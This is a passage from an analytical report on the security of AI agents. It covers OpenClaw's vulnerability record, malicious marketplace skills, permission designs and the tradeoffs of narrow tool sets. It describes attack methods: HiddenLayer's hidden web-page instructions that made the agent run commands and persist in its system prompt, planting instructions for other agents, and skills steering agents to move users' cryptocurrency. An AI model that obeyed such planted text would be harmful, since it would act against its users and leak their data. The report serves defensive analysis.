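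The AgentDyn benchmark tests this harder case by putting the information the agent needs and the attack in the same document, so rules about which sources to trust can't separate them. *Environment Steering* (2026) used rules about the content instead, and reports that average attack success fell by 40.9% while task success rose by 6.5%. But whoever writes such rules has to anticipate what a harmful instruction will contain.

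The objection is weaker when untrusted text affects what the agent does but not what authority it needs. For example, a customer might ask whether her sofa will arrive before she moves house. The company can decide in advance that, for delivery questions, the agent may read the customer's order, check the carrier's tracking page and reply to her. The answer depends on the tracking page, but the agent needs no other tools to give it. If the agent also proposes asking the warehouse to hurry, an employee can approve that one message.

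Similarly, a coding agent can't know which file it will edit until it has read an error message, but its user can still limit it to one project folder in advance. Setting limits in advance won't work for a task like Alice's, where the text determines which services the agent must use. Nobody knows how common such tasks are at work, because the experiments with these four systems used benchmarks or invented requests. Zhu and colleagues say they had to invent their requests because little real data is public.

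Limits set for one agent at a time can also miss risks that arise between agents. For example, one agent might be allowed to write to a shared folder, and another to read that folder and approve payments. Each permission looks reasonable, but an attacker who controls the first agent can plant instructions for the second. Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, proposes mapping which agents can influence one another and reviewing their combined permissions. The proposal is theoretical and meant to supplement systems such as Progent and MiniScope.

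### Adoption so far

No widely used agent product appears to have adopted any of these four designs by October 2026, though vendors may use similar methods without announcing them. Shi and colleagues connected Progent to LangChain and OpenAI's Agents SDK, two popular toolkits for building agents, and to the coding agent OpenHands, but only in their own experiments. Tallam and Miller described CaMeL as a promising prototype in 2025.

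Commercial products have mostly granted authority in simpler ways. Zhu and colleagues found in late 2025 that Claude asked for approval before every call to a tool the user had added, while Codex asked only before high-risk actions. Users who connected a service such as Gmail to ChatGPT or Claude approved a fixed set of permissions once, and the agent kept them for later tasks.

Some of those permissions were wider than the product's own features required. ChatGPT's Gmail connection offered only tools for reading emails but requested permission to change and delete them. It had access to 50 functions when 32 would have been enough. The team found six such cases across the ChatGPT and Claude connections it examined. In these cases, the vendors could have reduced the agent's authority without predicting the user's tasks, by requesting only the permissions their own tools required.

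A few products include parts of the idea, such as Cowork's limit to one selected folder, which requires no analysis of the request. Companies would have to do more work to go further, such as writing contracts for a hundred tools or rules for how data may move between them. Choosing between the systems would also be hard because, according to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, researchers have not agreed on how to evaluate them, and a fair comparison would have to include wrongly refused actions, delays and the burden on users as well as the attacks prevented.

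## Whether a large platform's failures come from its breadth: the record of OpenClaw

Researchers have documented OpenClaw's security failures in unusual detail, which makes it a good case for testing whether breadth itself makes a platform insecure. If breadth does, a company has a reason to avoid broad platforms altogether. But OpenClaw may have failed because its developers worked too fast, or because its popularity attracted more attackers and more people looking for flaws. In that case, a more careful team might be able to build an equally broad but much safer platform.

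### Growth since November 2025

OpenClaw first appeared in November 2025 as Clawdbot. It became Moltbot in January 2026 after a trademark dispute, then OpenClaw on 29 January. Within weeks it had more than 200,000 GitHub stars (bookmarks that show users' interest), according to Suwansathit and colleagues.

By April, OpenClaw had 15 messaging channels, including Telegram, Slack, WhatsApp and Microsoft Teams. Its agent could use a shell, edit files, control a browser and manage containers, which are isolated environments for running programs.

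The number of skills grew fastest. ClawHub, OpenClaw's public marketplace, had 2,857 skills at the start of February and over 10,700 by 16 February, according to *ClawHavoc* (2026) by the security company Koi. *ClawHub Security Signals*, by Koc, Erichsen and colleagues, counted 67,453 on 31 May, almost 24 times as many as in early February. The security company Snyk (2026) reports that publishing a skill required only a text file of instructions and a GitHub account at least a week old.

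A central program called the gateway connects the channel adapters to the agent, and the agent to a separate process that filters and runs commands on the user's computer. Suwansathit and colleagues found that each of these parts applied its own rules for what to trust, and no single check covered the whole route from message to command.

### The stated trust boundary

In early May 2026, OpenClaw's documentation described a personal assistant with "one trusted operator boundary per gateway". By July, OpenClaw had widened the boundary to a single operator or a team whose members trust each other. The September version, *Security trust model*, keeps the wider boundary and still excludes users who might act against one another. It explains that everyone who can message an agent with tools shares that agent's authority.

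Suppose a company adds OpenClaw to its Slack workspace, and the personnel manager connects a folder of salary records. Any colleague who is allowed to message the agent can now ask it to open that folder, because OpenClaw doesn't record that only the manager was supposed to use the folder. Giving each employee a separate conversation helps with privacy but doesn't change what the agent can open. By default, an agent running outside a sandbox can also read the transcripts of other users' conversations on the same gateway. An outsider could exploit this access by planting an instruction in a document that an employee asks the agent to read.

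OpenClaw recommends a separate gateway for each group that needs protection from the others, preferably on a separate computer. This weakens the argument that one shared platform is easier to maintain, since 30 departments that must keep data from each other would need 30 gateways. OpenClaw Enterprise is supposed to let such teams share an installation. The company's email assistant also falls outside the standard boundary, because its messages come from strangers who have no reason to trust one another.

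### Tracing 470 flaws to parts of the platform

Between 31 January and 15 April 2026, researchers filed 470 security advisories against OpenClaw, more than six a day. Each advisory describes one flaw and how serious it is. Suwansathit and colleagues sorted the advisories by the part of the platform where the vulnerable operation took place. For representative flaws, they compared the code before and after the patch to find which assumption had failed.

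Their counts give a rough idea of how many of these flaws a narrow agent could have had. The last column below assumes an agent with one channel and no shell, browser, file access or skills.

| Part of OpenClaw | Advisories | In the narrow agent |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway | 121 | A simpler control service |
| Messaging channels | 119 | One channel instead of 15 |
| Command filter | 77 | Absent |
| Tools for commands, files and the browser | 69 | Mostly absent |
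| Container sandbox | 39 | Mostly unnecessary |
| Plugins and skills | 28 | Absent |
| Text in the model's prompt | 11 | Present |
| User's operating system | 3 | Mostly out of reach |
| Connection to the model's provider | 2 | Present |
| Messages between agents | 1 | Absent |

About 46% of the advisories (217) concern parts the narrow agent would not have or would barely use. Another 51% (240) concern the gateway and the channels, which it would have in a smaller form. Only 13 advisories concern parts it would have in full.

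These shares show where people found flaws in one program, but they are a poor measure of how much harm the flaws did. A company that writes its own narrow agent would also introduce new flaws, and perhaps nobody would have looked for them.

### Exposed controls and permissive defaults

MITRE (2026), a US non-profit that maintains the ATLAS catalogue of attacks on AI systems, investigated four OpenClaw cases in February. In the first, dated 25 January, a researcher found hundreds of OpenClaw control interfaces open to the public internet. The researcher could read the credentials for connected services from OpenClaw's configuration file. By typing requests into the chat window, the researcher also got the agent to use its skills and gained full control of its container.

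An administrator can also leave a narrow agent open to the internet, but an intruder would gain less from it. An exposed airline agent would let a stranger look up and refund tickets, which is serious for the airline, but it would not hold the credentials for someone's email, calendar and chat accounts.

OpenClaw now has an audit command that warns administrators about exposed gateways and other risky settings. Administrators have to run it and act on the warnings, so it can reduce the number of exposed agents, but some may remain.

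Some of the risk comes from OpenClaw's default settings. In May, its documentation advised users to "start with the smallest access that still works", yet the default let the agent run commands on the user's computer without asking. OpenClaw calls this default intentional and suitable for a single trusted operator, but a company that installs the platform without changing it gets an agent with far more access than the documentation recommends.

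OpenClaw made a similar choice in version 2.0, released in August. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026), a summary of an article in The Register, reports that the release added a sandbox for untrusted code but left it off by default. The release also added a store for passwords and keys but did not encrypt them on disk. OpenClaw had been public for nine months by then, so early haste can't fully explain why the sandbox was left off. The same release simplified installation and postponed complicated settings, which suggests that ease of use was a priority. An agent without a shell doesn't have a sandbox setting that could be left off.

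### Flaws in the code

Exploiting the best-known flaw, CVE-2026-25253, took only one click on a malicious link. MITRE explains that the linked page could send requests to the gateway on the user's computer, and the gateway accepted them as if they came from the user. The whole attack took milliseconds and let the attacker change the agent's configuration, turn off requests for confirmation, escape the sandbox and run commands on the computer.

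Web developers have long known about forged requests of this kind, and a narrow agent with a local control page could have the same flaw. The attacker's options after that depend on the agent's breadth. They could reach a shell through OpenClaw, while the restricted email assistant, which can only pick one of four actions, could let them send standard letters to customers.

Suwansathit and colleagues describe a different attack that combined three flaws in the gateway and its connections. A tool call could make OpenClaw connect to a gateway chosen by the attacker and send it the user's access token. With that token, the attacker could change the list of commands that OpenClaw ran without approval. The advisories rated each flaw on its own as moderate or high, but together the flaws led from a tool call to full control of the user's computer. Developers patched all three, but the researchers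 argue that similar chains remain possible as long as no single check follows a request from the model to the final command.

Several channel adapters checked senders against the list of authorised people by comparing display names, which users can change. On Nextcloud Talk, a workplace chat service, anyone who changed their name to "alice" could pass as an authorised user named Alice. Telegram usernames have a related problem, because a stranger can claim one that its owner has given up.

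In the February data, 13 of the 35 channel advisories had this cause. All the platforms involved documented a permanent identifier that the adapters could have used. OpenClaw's developers considered matching by username a feature, and their tests confirmed that it worked. The Telegram patch reversed that test, which now checks that OpenClaw rejects usernames.

This fix addressed the cause, at least for users who keep the standard settings. But in May, OpenClaw's documentation still listed an option to allow name matching on eight channels. The option has "dangerously" in its name and is presumably there for administrators who want the convenience.

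The command filter, which an agent without a shell wouldn't need, was harder to repair. It classified commands as safe or unsafe based on their text. In one case, it blocked a dangerous option by its full name, but the program also accepted a shortened form. In another, the user approved a program that can act as many other programs, and OpenClaw then let it run almost anything. Suwansathit and colleagues trace both failures to the assumption that a command's text reveals what it will do. Developers fixed these cases, but others are likely to exist because shell commands vary so much.

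The sandbox had few protections of its own. OpenClaw passed the sandbox's settings directly to Docker, the software that runs the containers, without checking whether they would allow an escape. The patch removed six lines and added 691, including a new file that checks the settings. Suwansathit and colleagues conclude that the developers built the sandbox for function first and added protection afterwards.

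By September, a professional audit had found fewer serious problems. The security company Trail of Bits examined OpenClaw through an OpenAI programme and confirmed 24 vulnerabilities, of which two were high severity, 16 medium and six low, according to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026). None was critical, whereas the earlier count included seven critical advisories for the gateway alone. OpenClaw says it fixed everything that needed action. The two totals aren't directly comparable, because one team working for a limited time will find less than many researchers filing reports over months.

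The kinds of flaw are more informative than their number. Auditors found that permissions did not always carry over from one step of a request to the next, that different parts of the program used different names for the same thing, and that the action OpenClaw took could differ from the one it had checked. Running tasks sometimes kept their access after an administrator had revoked it. These flaws arise where parts of a program interact, and a large platform has more such places. They also resemble a problem that Suwansathit and colleagues had criticised in April, the lack of an overall check.

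### Malicious skills in the marketplace

Attackers began publishing malicious skills on ClawHub almost as soon as it became popular. Oren Yomtov, a researcher at Koi, examined all 2,857 skills with the help of his own OpenClaw agent and identified 341 as malicious. Of these, 335 seemed to belong to one campaign. They looked like useful tools, such as a cryptocurrency tracker or a video summariser, but their instructions required the user to first install another program, which stole passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets.

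Suwansathit and colleagues point out that this attack bypassed OpenClaw's command filter because the user, not the agent, ran the program. In two other skills, Koi found a command hidden among hundreds of lines of working code, so using either skill normally gave the attacker access to the computer.

Published counts of malicious skills differ widely, mostly because they count different things.

| Source and date | Skills examined | Count | What the count covers |
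|---|---|---|---|
| Koi, early February | 2,857 | 341 | Malicious skills validated by a researcher |
| Snyk, 5 February | 3,984 | 76 | Malicious skills confirmed by human reviewers |
| Koi, 16 February | Over 10,700 | 824 | Malicious skills after further scanning |
| Koc and colleagues, 31 May | 67,453 | 206 | Skills that an automated review judged malicious |

Snyk found a security issue of some kind, such as an accidentally published key, in 1,467 skills, though its headline calls these "malicious payloads". Only 534 skills had a critical issue. Snyk's technical report, *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026), confirms the figure of 76 malicious payloads. Snyk's staff reviewed only hundreds of the 3,984 skills by hand, so the sample could contain more. The skills came from ClawHub and one other marketplace.

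VPN Central's *ClawHavoc Poisons OpenClaw ClawHub with 1,184 Malicious Skills* gives an even higher figure of 1,184. It links the skills to 12 accounts, one of which published 677. The number of skills is therefore a poor measure of the number of attackers.

The apparent drop in the share of malicious skills, from 12% in Koi's first count to 0.3% in May, doesn't establish that ClawHub became 40 times safer. The May data covers skills that were public on a single day, after ClawHub had removed many malicious ones, and a language model produced almost all of the verdicts. Koc and colleagues say they are not estimating how common malicious skills are. Their review also labelled 25,504 skills "suspicious", a much broader category that includes legitimate skills with a lot of authority.

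A narrow agent with no marketplace would have avoided all of these malicious skills, but so would a broad agent whose owner installed only skills the company had written or checked. The marketplace is one form of breadth, and a company can reject it while keeping the shell, the browser and the integrations. Software package registries have suffered similar attacks for years, though Snyk warns that a malicious skill is worse because it receives all of the agent's permissions.

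Removing individual malicious skills did not solve the problem. Snyk's *Inside the 'clawdhub' Malicious Campaign* describes a fake tool that disappeared from ClawHub on 3 February while a variant with nearly 100 installations remained available. ClawHub then began to screen skills automatically, but Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found five malicious skills between February and May that the screening had not blocked.

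One of the five skills hid its harmful instructions in a file padded with 22 megabytes of filler, apparently because scanners often skip very large files. Another security company had reported this skill in March, but users could still download it in mid-May. Two others worked without conventional malware. One gave financial advice that it fetched from the publisher's server each time, so the publisher could change the advice after ClawHub had reviewed the skill. Its recommendations came with links that earned the publisher a commission. The other got agents to pool their users' cryptocurrency in a wallet that the skill's operator controlled.

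ClawHub deleted all five skills and banned the accounts after Unit 42 reported them. Five is a small number among tens of thousands, but it includes only the skills that one team caught.

Better scanning should help, although Koc and colleagues found that scanners rarely agree. VirusTotal, which combines the results of many antivirus programs, flagged 150 of the 206 skills judged malicious. NVIDIA's SkillSpector, which looks for risky instructions and permissions, flagged only 14 of the 206 but 75% of the suspicious skills. Of all flagged skills, 82% were flagged by only one scanner. A marketplace would let most flagged skills through if it blocked only those flagged by several scanners, but it would reject many useful ones if it blocked every flagged skill.

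### Instructions from connected channels and web pages

In the last of MITRE's four cases, dated 3 February, researchers at the security company HiddenLayer hid instructions in a web page. The instructions imitated the markers OpenClaw uses to structure a conversation. When the agent read the page, it ran a command without the user's approval. The command saved further instructions where OpenClaw would load them into future system prompts, so the attacker could keep controlling the agent after the page was closed.

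A narrow agent can also follow instructions in a malicious page or email, but the rest of this attack would fail if the agent could not run commands or edit its own instructions. MITRE adds that OpenClaw stored web pages, user requests and the output of skills in the same memory, without recording which sources deserved trust.

Connected channels can carry instructions in places where users may not expect them. Suwansathit and colleagues describe one advisory in which OpenClaw copied information about a Slack channel into the system prompt, and another in which it copied text from error logs into the prompt. OpenClaw's developers had treated this text as harmless background. Each new integration brings more such text, and someone has to decide how OpenClaw should handle it.

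OpenClaw can pass messages between agents. At first it recorded such a message as though a user had typed it, so an attacker who controlled one agent could give orders to another. A later patch records where the message came from and adds a short label for the model to read. Ordinary code also keeps these messages out of the summaries saved to memory. That restriction is firm, whereas the model may read the label and still follow the message.

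Only 11 of the 470 advisories concern text in the model's prompt, but this probably understates the problem. According to its documentation, OpenClaw usually closes reports of prompt injection without action unless the attack also gets past a login, a rule or a sandbox. If researchers knew this, they may have filed fewer reports. OpenClaw tells users to assume that an attacker can manipulate the model, and to limit what the agent can reach. This approach is consistent with the view that no patch can fully fix prompt injection, but it leaves much of the work to whoever sets up the agent.

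### Breadth or haste

MITRE's investigation supports the view that breadth was responsible for OpenClaw's failures. It concludes that the platform's attack surface "expands dramatically" as integrations with data sources, services and skills increase. In all four of its cases, the attacker benefited from the agent's wide access, even when the first mistake was ordinary. TechRadar's *OpenClaw is creating a new privileged access problem for security teams*, an opinion article from November 2026, similarly objects that one assistant has access to systems that organisations used to secure separately.

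There is also good evidence of haste. Suwansathit and colleagues found that many patches needed no new technology, and that developers could have written the correct version from the start. OpenClaw became popular before it had a mature process for handling vulnerability reports. Researchers filed 73 advisories by 16 February and another 150 in the following 12 days, while developers were still patching the flaws in the first group. Trend Micro, another security company, argues that OpenClaw amplifies existing kinds of risk without creating new ones.

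The mistake with display names shows how breadth and poor design can work together. The developers could have made it only once with a single channel, but they repeated it across 15 separately written adapters. Yet Suwansathit and colleagues say that one shared identity check, written and audited once, would have prevented all 13 of these flaws without removing any channels.

Some of OpenClaw's failures have faded as the project matured, but others have continued in a different form, which suggests that haste was not the only cause. The name-matching flaws are gone from the standard settings, and the September audit found nothing critical. However, malicious skills got past the new screening, flaws still appeared where parts of the platform meet, and users still have to plan for prompt injection. A company could therefore expect a careful team to make fewer coding mistakes in a broad platform,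 but not to remove the risk of letting an agent with wide authority read a stranger's text.

### Scrutiny, popularity and the missing comparison

The number of advisories depends on how hard people look for flaws as well as on how many exist. OpenClaw's fame attracted researchers, some of whom work for companies that sell protection against the problems they find. Koi and Snyk both end their reports by offering their own scanners, though this doesn't make their findings wrong. A less famous platform with the same flaws would have a much shorter record of reported problems.

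The count also depends on what a project chooses to publish. OpenCode, a coding agent with more than 218,000 stars on GitHub, had a flaw that could let a malicious tool server run code on a developer's computer. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Warn OpenCode Quietly Patched Critical RCE Flaw*, the researchers who found it considered it critical. The company behind OpenCode said malicious tool servers were outside its threat model, then fixed the flaw on 28 September without issuing an advisory, so a comparison based on advisories would have missed it.

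Popularity affects the number of attacks too. TechRadar expects attackers to study a widely used assistant more closely, since a method that works on one installation may work on many others. A narrow agent with as many users would presumably attract attention as well, but an attacker who broke into it would gain access to less. Nobody has published a reliable count of OpenClaw users or of successful attacks on them, so the risk per user can't be calculated. GitHub stars don't help much, because people can star a project without installing it.

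The ideal comparison for OpenClaw would be a narrow agent with a similar number of users and similar scrutiny, but none has a comparable public record. Coding agents are a partial substitute. Cybernews' *Claude Code's preview pane could leak your secrets* describes a flaw in the desktop version of Claude Code that Anthropic rated 8.7 out of 10. A malicious file in a code project could steal a developer's credentials when Claude Code displayed it. The researchers found a way around Anthropic's first patch.

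Claude Code had a serious flaw even though a large company makes it and it isn't built around 15 messaging platforms, so such flaws don't require an inexperienced team or many channels. But Claude Code and OpenCode are closer to general-purpose platforms than to narrow agents, so their problems aren't evidence of how a narrow agent would have done.

Researchers could get closer to an answer by testing which of the 470 advisories still matter in a restricted configuration of OpenClaw. Its documentation includes one that accepts only local connections and blocks command execution, file tools and automation. Since the developers, code, popularity and scrutiny would be the same, any difference would come from the reduced authority. Suwansathit and colleagues do not report such a test. The smaller rebuilds of OpenClaw would allow a similar comparison, though with different code.

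The test would probably underestimate the security benefit of a purpose-built narrow agent, because disabling a tool in the settings is a weaker restriction than leaving it out. An attacker exploiting CVE-2026-25253 could rewrite OpenClaw's configuration and turn off its protections, but could not have re-enabled a shell in an agent built without one.

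## What is lost when capabilities are removed

Leaving the shell out of an agent limits what its owner can do with it, as well as what an attacker can do. The restricted version of the company's email assistant can only send an order status, return instructions or an account link, or pass the email to an employee. How much the company loses depends on what its customers ask for and how many of those requests a broader agent would have handled correctly.

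### Four losses for the company assistant

Some tasks become impossible. If a customer writes to change her delivery address, the assistant can't do it because none of its four actions changes a record. The company can make a task like this possible again by adding another narrow tool, such as one that changes the address on the sender's own order before it ships.

Tasks that involve several systems, such as telling a customer whether her sofa will arrive before she moves house, are harder to recover. The company could build a narrow agent for each system, but an employee would have to copy information from one to the next. Connecting the agents would avoid this but reopen a path from a stranger's email to private data.

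A broad agent would fail at some of these tasks too. In *TRAJECT-Bench* (2025), a test of how well models use tools, every model did worse as tasks required more tools, with the steepest drop between three and five tools. The company should therefore compare its narrow agent with a realistic broad agent, not a perfect one.

Other losses come from tasks nobody foresaw. Suppose a carrier goes out of business overnight and hundreds of customers ask what will happen to their orders. A general agent could look up the affected orders and start replying that morning. The narrow assistant would pass every email to an employee until a developer added a suitable action, and by then employees might already have answered most customers.

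Employees also have to do the work that the narrow agent can't. Suppose the company gets 500 emails a day, the four actions cover 70% of them, and an employee needs 4 minutes for each of the rest. Those 150 emails would take 10 hours a day. If a broader agent could handle 90%, the remaining 50 would take only 3 hours and 20 minutes. But if someone also had to spend a minute checking each of the broader agent's 450 replies, that would add 7 hours and 30 minutes. The total would be 10 hours and 50 minutes, which is more than with the narrow agent.

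### Narrow tools and enforced rules

Hong and colleagues measured how restrictions affect task success, using the three agents whose rules they had analysed. The airline agent had 50 tasks, the in-car assistant 100 and the medical records assistant 300. A separate language model simulated the user. Every version of each agent had the full rules in its system prompt. One version relied on the agent's model to follow them, while another also enforced rules in ordinary program code.

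For medical records, the team also compared the benchmark's two original generic tools, which required the model to write each web request itself, with the eight specific tools that replaced them.

| Agent and model | Tools and rules | Runs with a violation | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, GPT-4o | Rules in the prompt only | 52% | 36% |
| Airline, GPT-4o | Rules also in code | 0% | 48% |
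| Airline, GPT-5 | Rules in the prompt only | 20% | 68% |
| Airline, GPT-5 | Rules also in code | 0% | 70% |
| In-car, GPT-5 | Rules in the prompt only | 21% | 59% |
| In-car, GPT-5 | Rules also in code | 0% | 72% |
| Medical, GPT-5 | Two generic tools, rules in the prompt only | 39% | 64% |
| Medical, GPT-5 | Eight specific tools, rules in the prompt only | 23% | 59% |
| Medical, GPT-5 | Eight specific tools, rules also in code | 0% | 67% |

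The zeros follow from the experiment's design, because the code rejects any tool call that breaks one of its rules and the team counted only violations that this code can detect. In the other versions, the same checks recorded violations without blocking them. The figures exclude breaches of rules that code can't check, such as a ban on inventing facts.

Some checks needed information that the ordinary tools didn't require, such as the identity of the person cancelling a ticket. The team paused the agent, asked the model to repeat the call with the extra information, and let the original run continue. If the model couldn't supply the information, the team counted the run as a violation. In about 10% of the airline runs with GPT-5 and about 10% of the medical runs with generic tools, the team couldn't tell whether the agent had broken a rule.

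The team also wrote medical tasks in which the user tries to make the agent break a rule, and ran a sample of 50. The agent broke a rule in 78% of runs with the generic tools and 62% with the eight specific ones. The narrower tools helped here, but the agent still broke a rule in most runs until code enforced the rules.

The team compared task success with McNemar's test, which is based only on the tasks that one version completed and the other did not. The medical agent completed 67% of its tasks with specific tools and enforced rules, compared with 64% with generic tools, but this difference was not significant (p = 0.27). If the two versions were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 27% of the time. Task success rose from 59% to 67% when the team enforced the rules, and this improvement was significant (p < 0.01).

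It is less clear whether narrowing the medical tools reduced task success. Success fell from 64% to 59%, a difference of about 15 of 300 tasks, and the team reports no significance test. Enforcing the rules more than made up for the drop, so a company that did both would have seen no measurable loss on these tasks.

Enforced rules significantly improved the in-car assistant (p < 0.01) but not the airline agent (p = 0.18 with GPT-4o and 1.00 with GPT-5). The airline test had only 50 tasks, so the two-point gain with GPT-5 comes from a single task. The team warns that its tests may detect only large effects, so they could have missed a small loss.

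The airline agent may have benefited from the choice of tasks as well as from the error messages that blocked calls return. Some of its simulated customers ask for things the rules forbid, such as a refund on a non-refundable flight. The agent succeeds at these tasks by not granting the request, so blocking the refund leads directly to the right result.

Other restrictions have reduced task completion more in limited tests. CaMeL left many AgentDojo tasks unfinished, and Risk-Aware Causal Gating blocked half of the tasks that needed authorisation when its risk setting was too low.

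### Why bounded tests miss the loss on open-ended work

The tasks in all three of these benchmarks fit the agent's job. The airline benchmark doesn't include a customer who wants the agent to find a hotel after a cancelled flight and charge it to her travel insurance. An agent's score doesn't drop for lacking a tool that no task requires, so these benchmarks can't measure what users lose without that tool.

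Suppose 60 of every 100 emails to the company fit one of the narrow assistant's four actions, and it handles 57 of those correctly. A broad agent handles 80% of emails correctly, whether or not they fit those actions. On a test of only the 60 suitable emails, the narrow assistant would score 95% and the broad agent 80%. On the whole inbox, the broad agent would complete 80 emails and the narrow assistant 57, with the rest going to employees.

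To measure this loss, researchers would have to collect requests before choosing the agent's tools, then run the same model with different sets of tools. *Eta Given Delta* (2026) carries out the second step. It tested GPT-5.3-Codex and Gemini 3.1 Pro with three sets of tools on 25 tasks that involved diagnosing software from its records. Removing the tools for reading staff discussions and feature plans made no significant difference, but removing the tool for reading system logs noticeably reduced accuracy.

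All 25 tasks concerned one kind of work, so the experiment doesn't show what an agent loses on unexpected requests. But a company could apply the method to a sample of last month's emails, removing one tool at a time. It would lose the least by giving up the tools whose removal made no difference. In this experiment, one of those tools was a connection to a chat service, where an attacker might plant text and an agent might post stolen data.

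A sample of past emails would still understate the loss, because customers who have learned that the assistant can't answer complicated questions may stop sending them. Employees may also stop thinking of jobs for an agent that has turned down most of their earlier requests.

### When fewer tools improve task success

Removing tools can also help an agent with the tasks it keeps, because tool descriptions can take up much of the prompt. *The 99% Success Paradox* (2026) cites an example from Anthropic in which the descriptions of 58 tools took up about 55,000 tokens before the agent had read a request. The most common mistakes were choosing the wrong tool and giving tools the wrong inputs, especially when tools had similar names.

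Having similar tools may reduce accuracy more than having many tools. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) found that models become less accurate at choosing among skills mainly when the skills are easy to confuse. If the email assistant had three tools for finding a customer, the company might improve its results by deleting two of them, without giving up any task.

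*ComplexMCP* (2026) found that several models completed fewer tasks as the number of irrelevant tools grew. *From REST to MCP* (2025) cites earlier work that found losses of 7% to 85% with larger tool catalogues. That range is too wide to predict the loss for any one agent.

*How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?* (2026) tested systems that search a catalogue of tools and show the model a shortlist. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose correctly 93.1% of the time when the system adjusted the length of the list to each request, against 87.1% when the list always had five tools. The gap was wider, 76.8% against 60.9%, when the right tool was on the list but not in first place.

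A shortlist can also leave out the tool the agent needs. In a catalogue of 3,251 tools, the fixed list of five included the right tool for 64.7% of requests overall, and the adjustable list included it for 61.9%. When the search ranked the right tool between sixth and twentieth, the fixed list always left it out, while the adjustable list included it for 16.7% of those requests.

Removing tools can make larger models perform worse. In *InData* (2025), a test of data analysis, large models did better with all 100 tools than with only the tools used in a known correct solution, while smaller models did better with the reduced set. The reduced set was enough to answer each question, but it may have ruled out other ways of reaching the answer.

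Most of these experiments changed which tools the model was shown for a request, not what the agent was allowed to do over a day's work. A shorter list makes it easier for the model to choose a tool, but it does little for security if it still includes the one tool an attacker needs. In the tests of Risk-Aware Causal Gating, the lists produced by keyword matching still included that tool.

### Vercel replaced 17 tools with two

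An agent can even have more authority with fewer tools. Vercel's *We removed 80% of our agent's tools*, from December 2025, describes changes to d0, an internal agent that answers employees' questions about company data. Vercel, which provides web hosting and software for developers, had given the first version of d0 17 tools, with separate ones for jobs such as searching the list of tables, planning a query and checking its syntax.

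Vercel describes the new version as having a single tool, but in the published code it has two, a shell and a tool for running database queries. To learn what a table contains, the agent uses ordinary commands to search files that describe the company's data, instead of calling special tools.

On five test questions, the old version answered four correctly and the new one answered all five. The average time fell from 274.8 to 77.4 seconds, the number of steps from about 12 to seven, and token use by 37%. A difference of one correct answer is little evidence of how reliable the new agent is. The savings in time and tokens are large, but they also come from only five questions. Vercel adds that the change worked only because its files were already clear and consistently named.

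Vercel made similar changes to other internal agents. Stephen (2026) reports in *How to build agents with filesystems and bash* that the cost of summarising a sales call fell from about $1.00 to $0.25 and that the summaries improved.

d0 has fewer tools after the change but more authority, because a shell can run any program available to it, while a tool that checks the syntax of a query can do only that. Vercel limits this authority by running the shell in a sandbox containing the descriptive files, and says that d0 queries the data warehouse through a read-only schema. An attacker who planted text in the data might get d0 to retrieve other records, but couldn't use this connection to change or delete them. Whether the attacker could send the records out would depend on the sandbox's outbound connections, which Vercel's account of the change doesn't describe.

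The email assistant would be riskier to change in this way because strangers write to it. If the company replaced the assistant's lookup tools with a shell and a database connection, it might then answer the question about the sofa. But a check built into a lookup tool, such as returning only the sender's record, wouldn't cover a query the model writes itself, so the company would have to put the same limit on the database connection.

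A later experiment suggests a shell isn't always the better tool either. In Vercel's *Testing if "bash is all you need"*, from January 2026, Ankur Goyal of the software-testing company Braintrust compared agents on questions about GitHub issues and proposed code changes. At first, an agent that could only query a database answered every question correctly, while one with a shell got 52.7% right and one that could only search and read files got 63%. The shell agent used about seven times as many tokens as the database agent.

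Some of the shell agent's failures came from slow software and mistakes in the answer key. After the teams fixed these, the gap narrowed considerably. An agent with both a shell and a database was the most reliable because it checked its database results against the files, but it used about twice as many tokens as the database agent. For structured data, a company could use the narrow tool and lose only some reliability. The shell is more useful when nobody knows in advance where the answer is.

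### Smaller rebuilds of OpenClaw

Some developers responded to OpenClaw's problems by writing smaller platforms. One of these, NanoClaw, appeared on 31 January 2026. Its creator, Gavriel Cohen, told VentureBeat that nobody could properly review a codebase as large as OpenClaw's. According to the NanoClaw project, NanoClaw now has about 29,300 lines of code and OpenClaw has 434,453, roughly 15 times as many. The comparison probably overstates the difference, because NanoClaw's core leaves out channels that users add later.

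Sandboxing is optional in OpenClaw, but NanoClaw runs every active session in its own container, where the agent can open only the files the user has shared with it. By default, NanoClaw keeps access keys outside the container, and a proxy adds them to outgoing requests. A planted instruction therefore can't make the agent read an unshared file or copy a key unless the attacker also finds a flaw in the isolation.

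The program comes without built-in channels, so a user who wants Telegram has a coding agent add it to their copy. This takes more work than switching on a setting, but an attacker can't exploit a channel adapter that isn't there, and about a quarter of OpenClaw's advisories concerned channels. However, users' copies gradually diverge, so a review of the original doesn't cover everything they run.

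An early version of NanoClaw had no dashboard or team support, according to ToolBrain's *NanoClaw Review*, which counted about 3,900 lines of code. If that count is right, the program has since grown more than sevenfold. It now offers 18 channels, compared with OpenClaw's 15 in April. A user who installs all 18 regains much of the breadth that NanoClaw originally left out.

NanoClaw claims that shell access is safe because commands run inside the container. The container protects other files on the computer, but an attacker can still misuse the files shared with it and, unless the proxy's rules block the request, the connected services. Sessions in the same group also share memory, so an instruction planted in one could take effect in another.

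NEAR AI's IronClaw sends every action through a single checkpoint, whichever channel the request came from, according to the company's *Introducing IronClaw 1.0* (2026). This should reduce the risk of the flaws that OpenClaw's inconsistent rules caused. The July release works on the command line, the web, Slack and Telegram.

IronClaw's *FEATURE PARITY*, last reviewed in March 2026, lists the OpenClaw features that users would have given up by choosing IronClaw at that time. IronClaw lacked browser automation, tools for PDFs and images, audio transcription, and channels including Discord and Microsoft Teams. The developers had ruled out phone apps for the time being. Some of these gaps may have closed before version 1.0.

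| What a rebuild left out | What users lose | What an attacker loses |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in channels (NanoClaw) | Quick set-up of each channel | Flaws in adapters that the user never installs |
| Access to the whole computer (NanoClaw) | Work on files they haven't shared | Files outside the container |
| Browser automation (IronClaw, March) | Tasks that require clicking through websites | Instructions on pages the browser would open |
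| The ClawHub marketplace (IronClaw, March) | Thousands of ready-made skills | Malicious skills published there |

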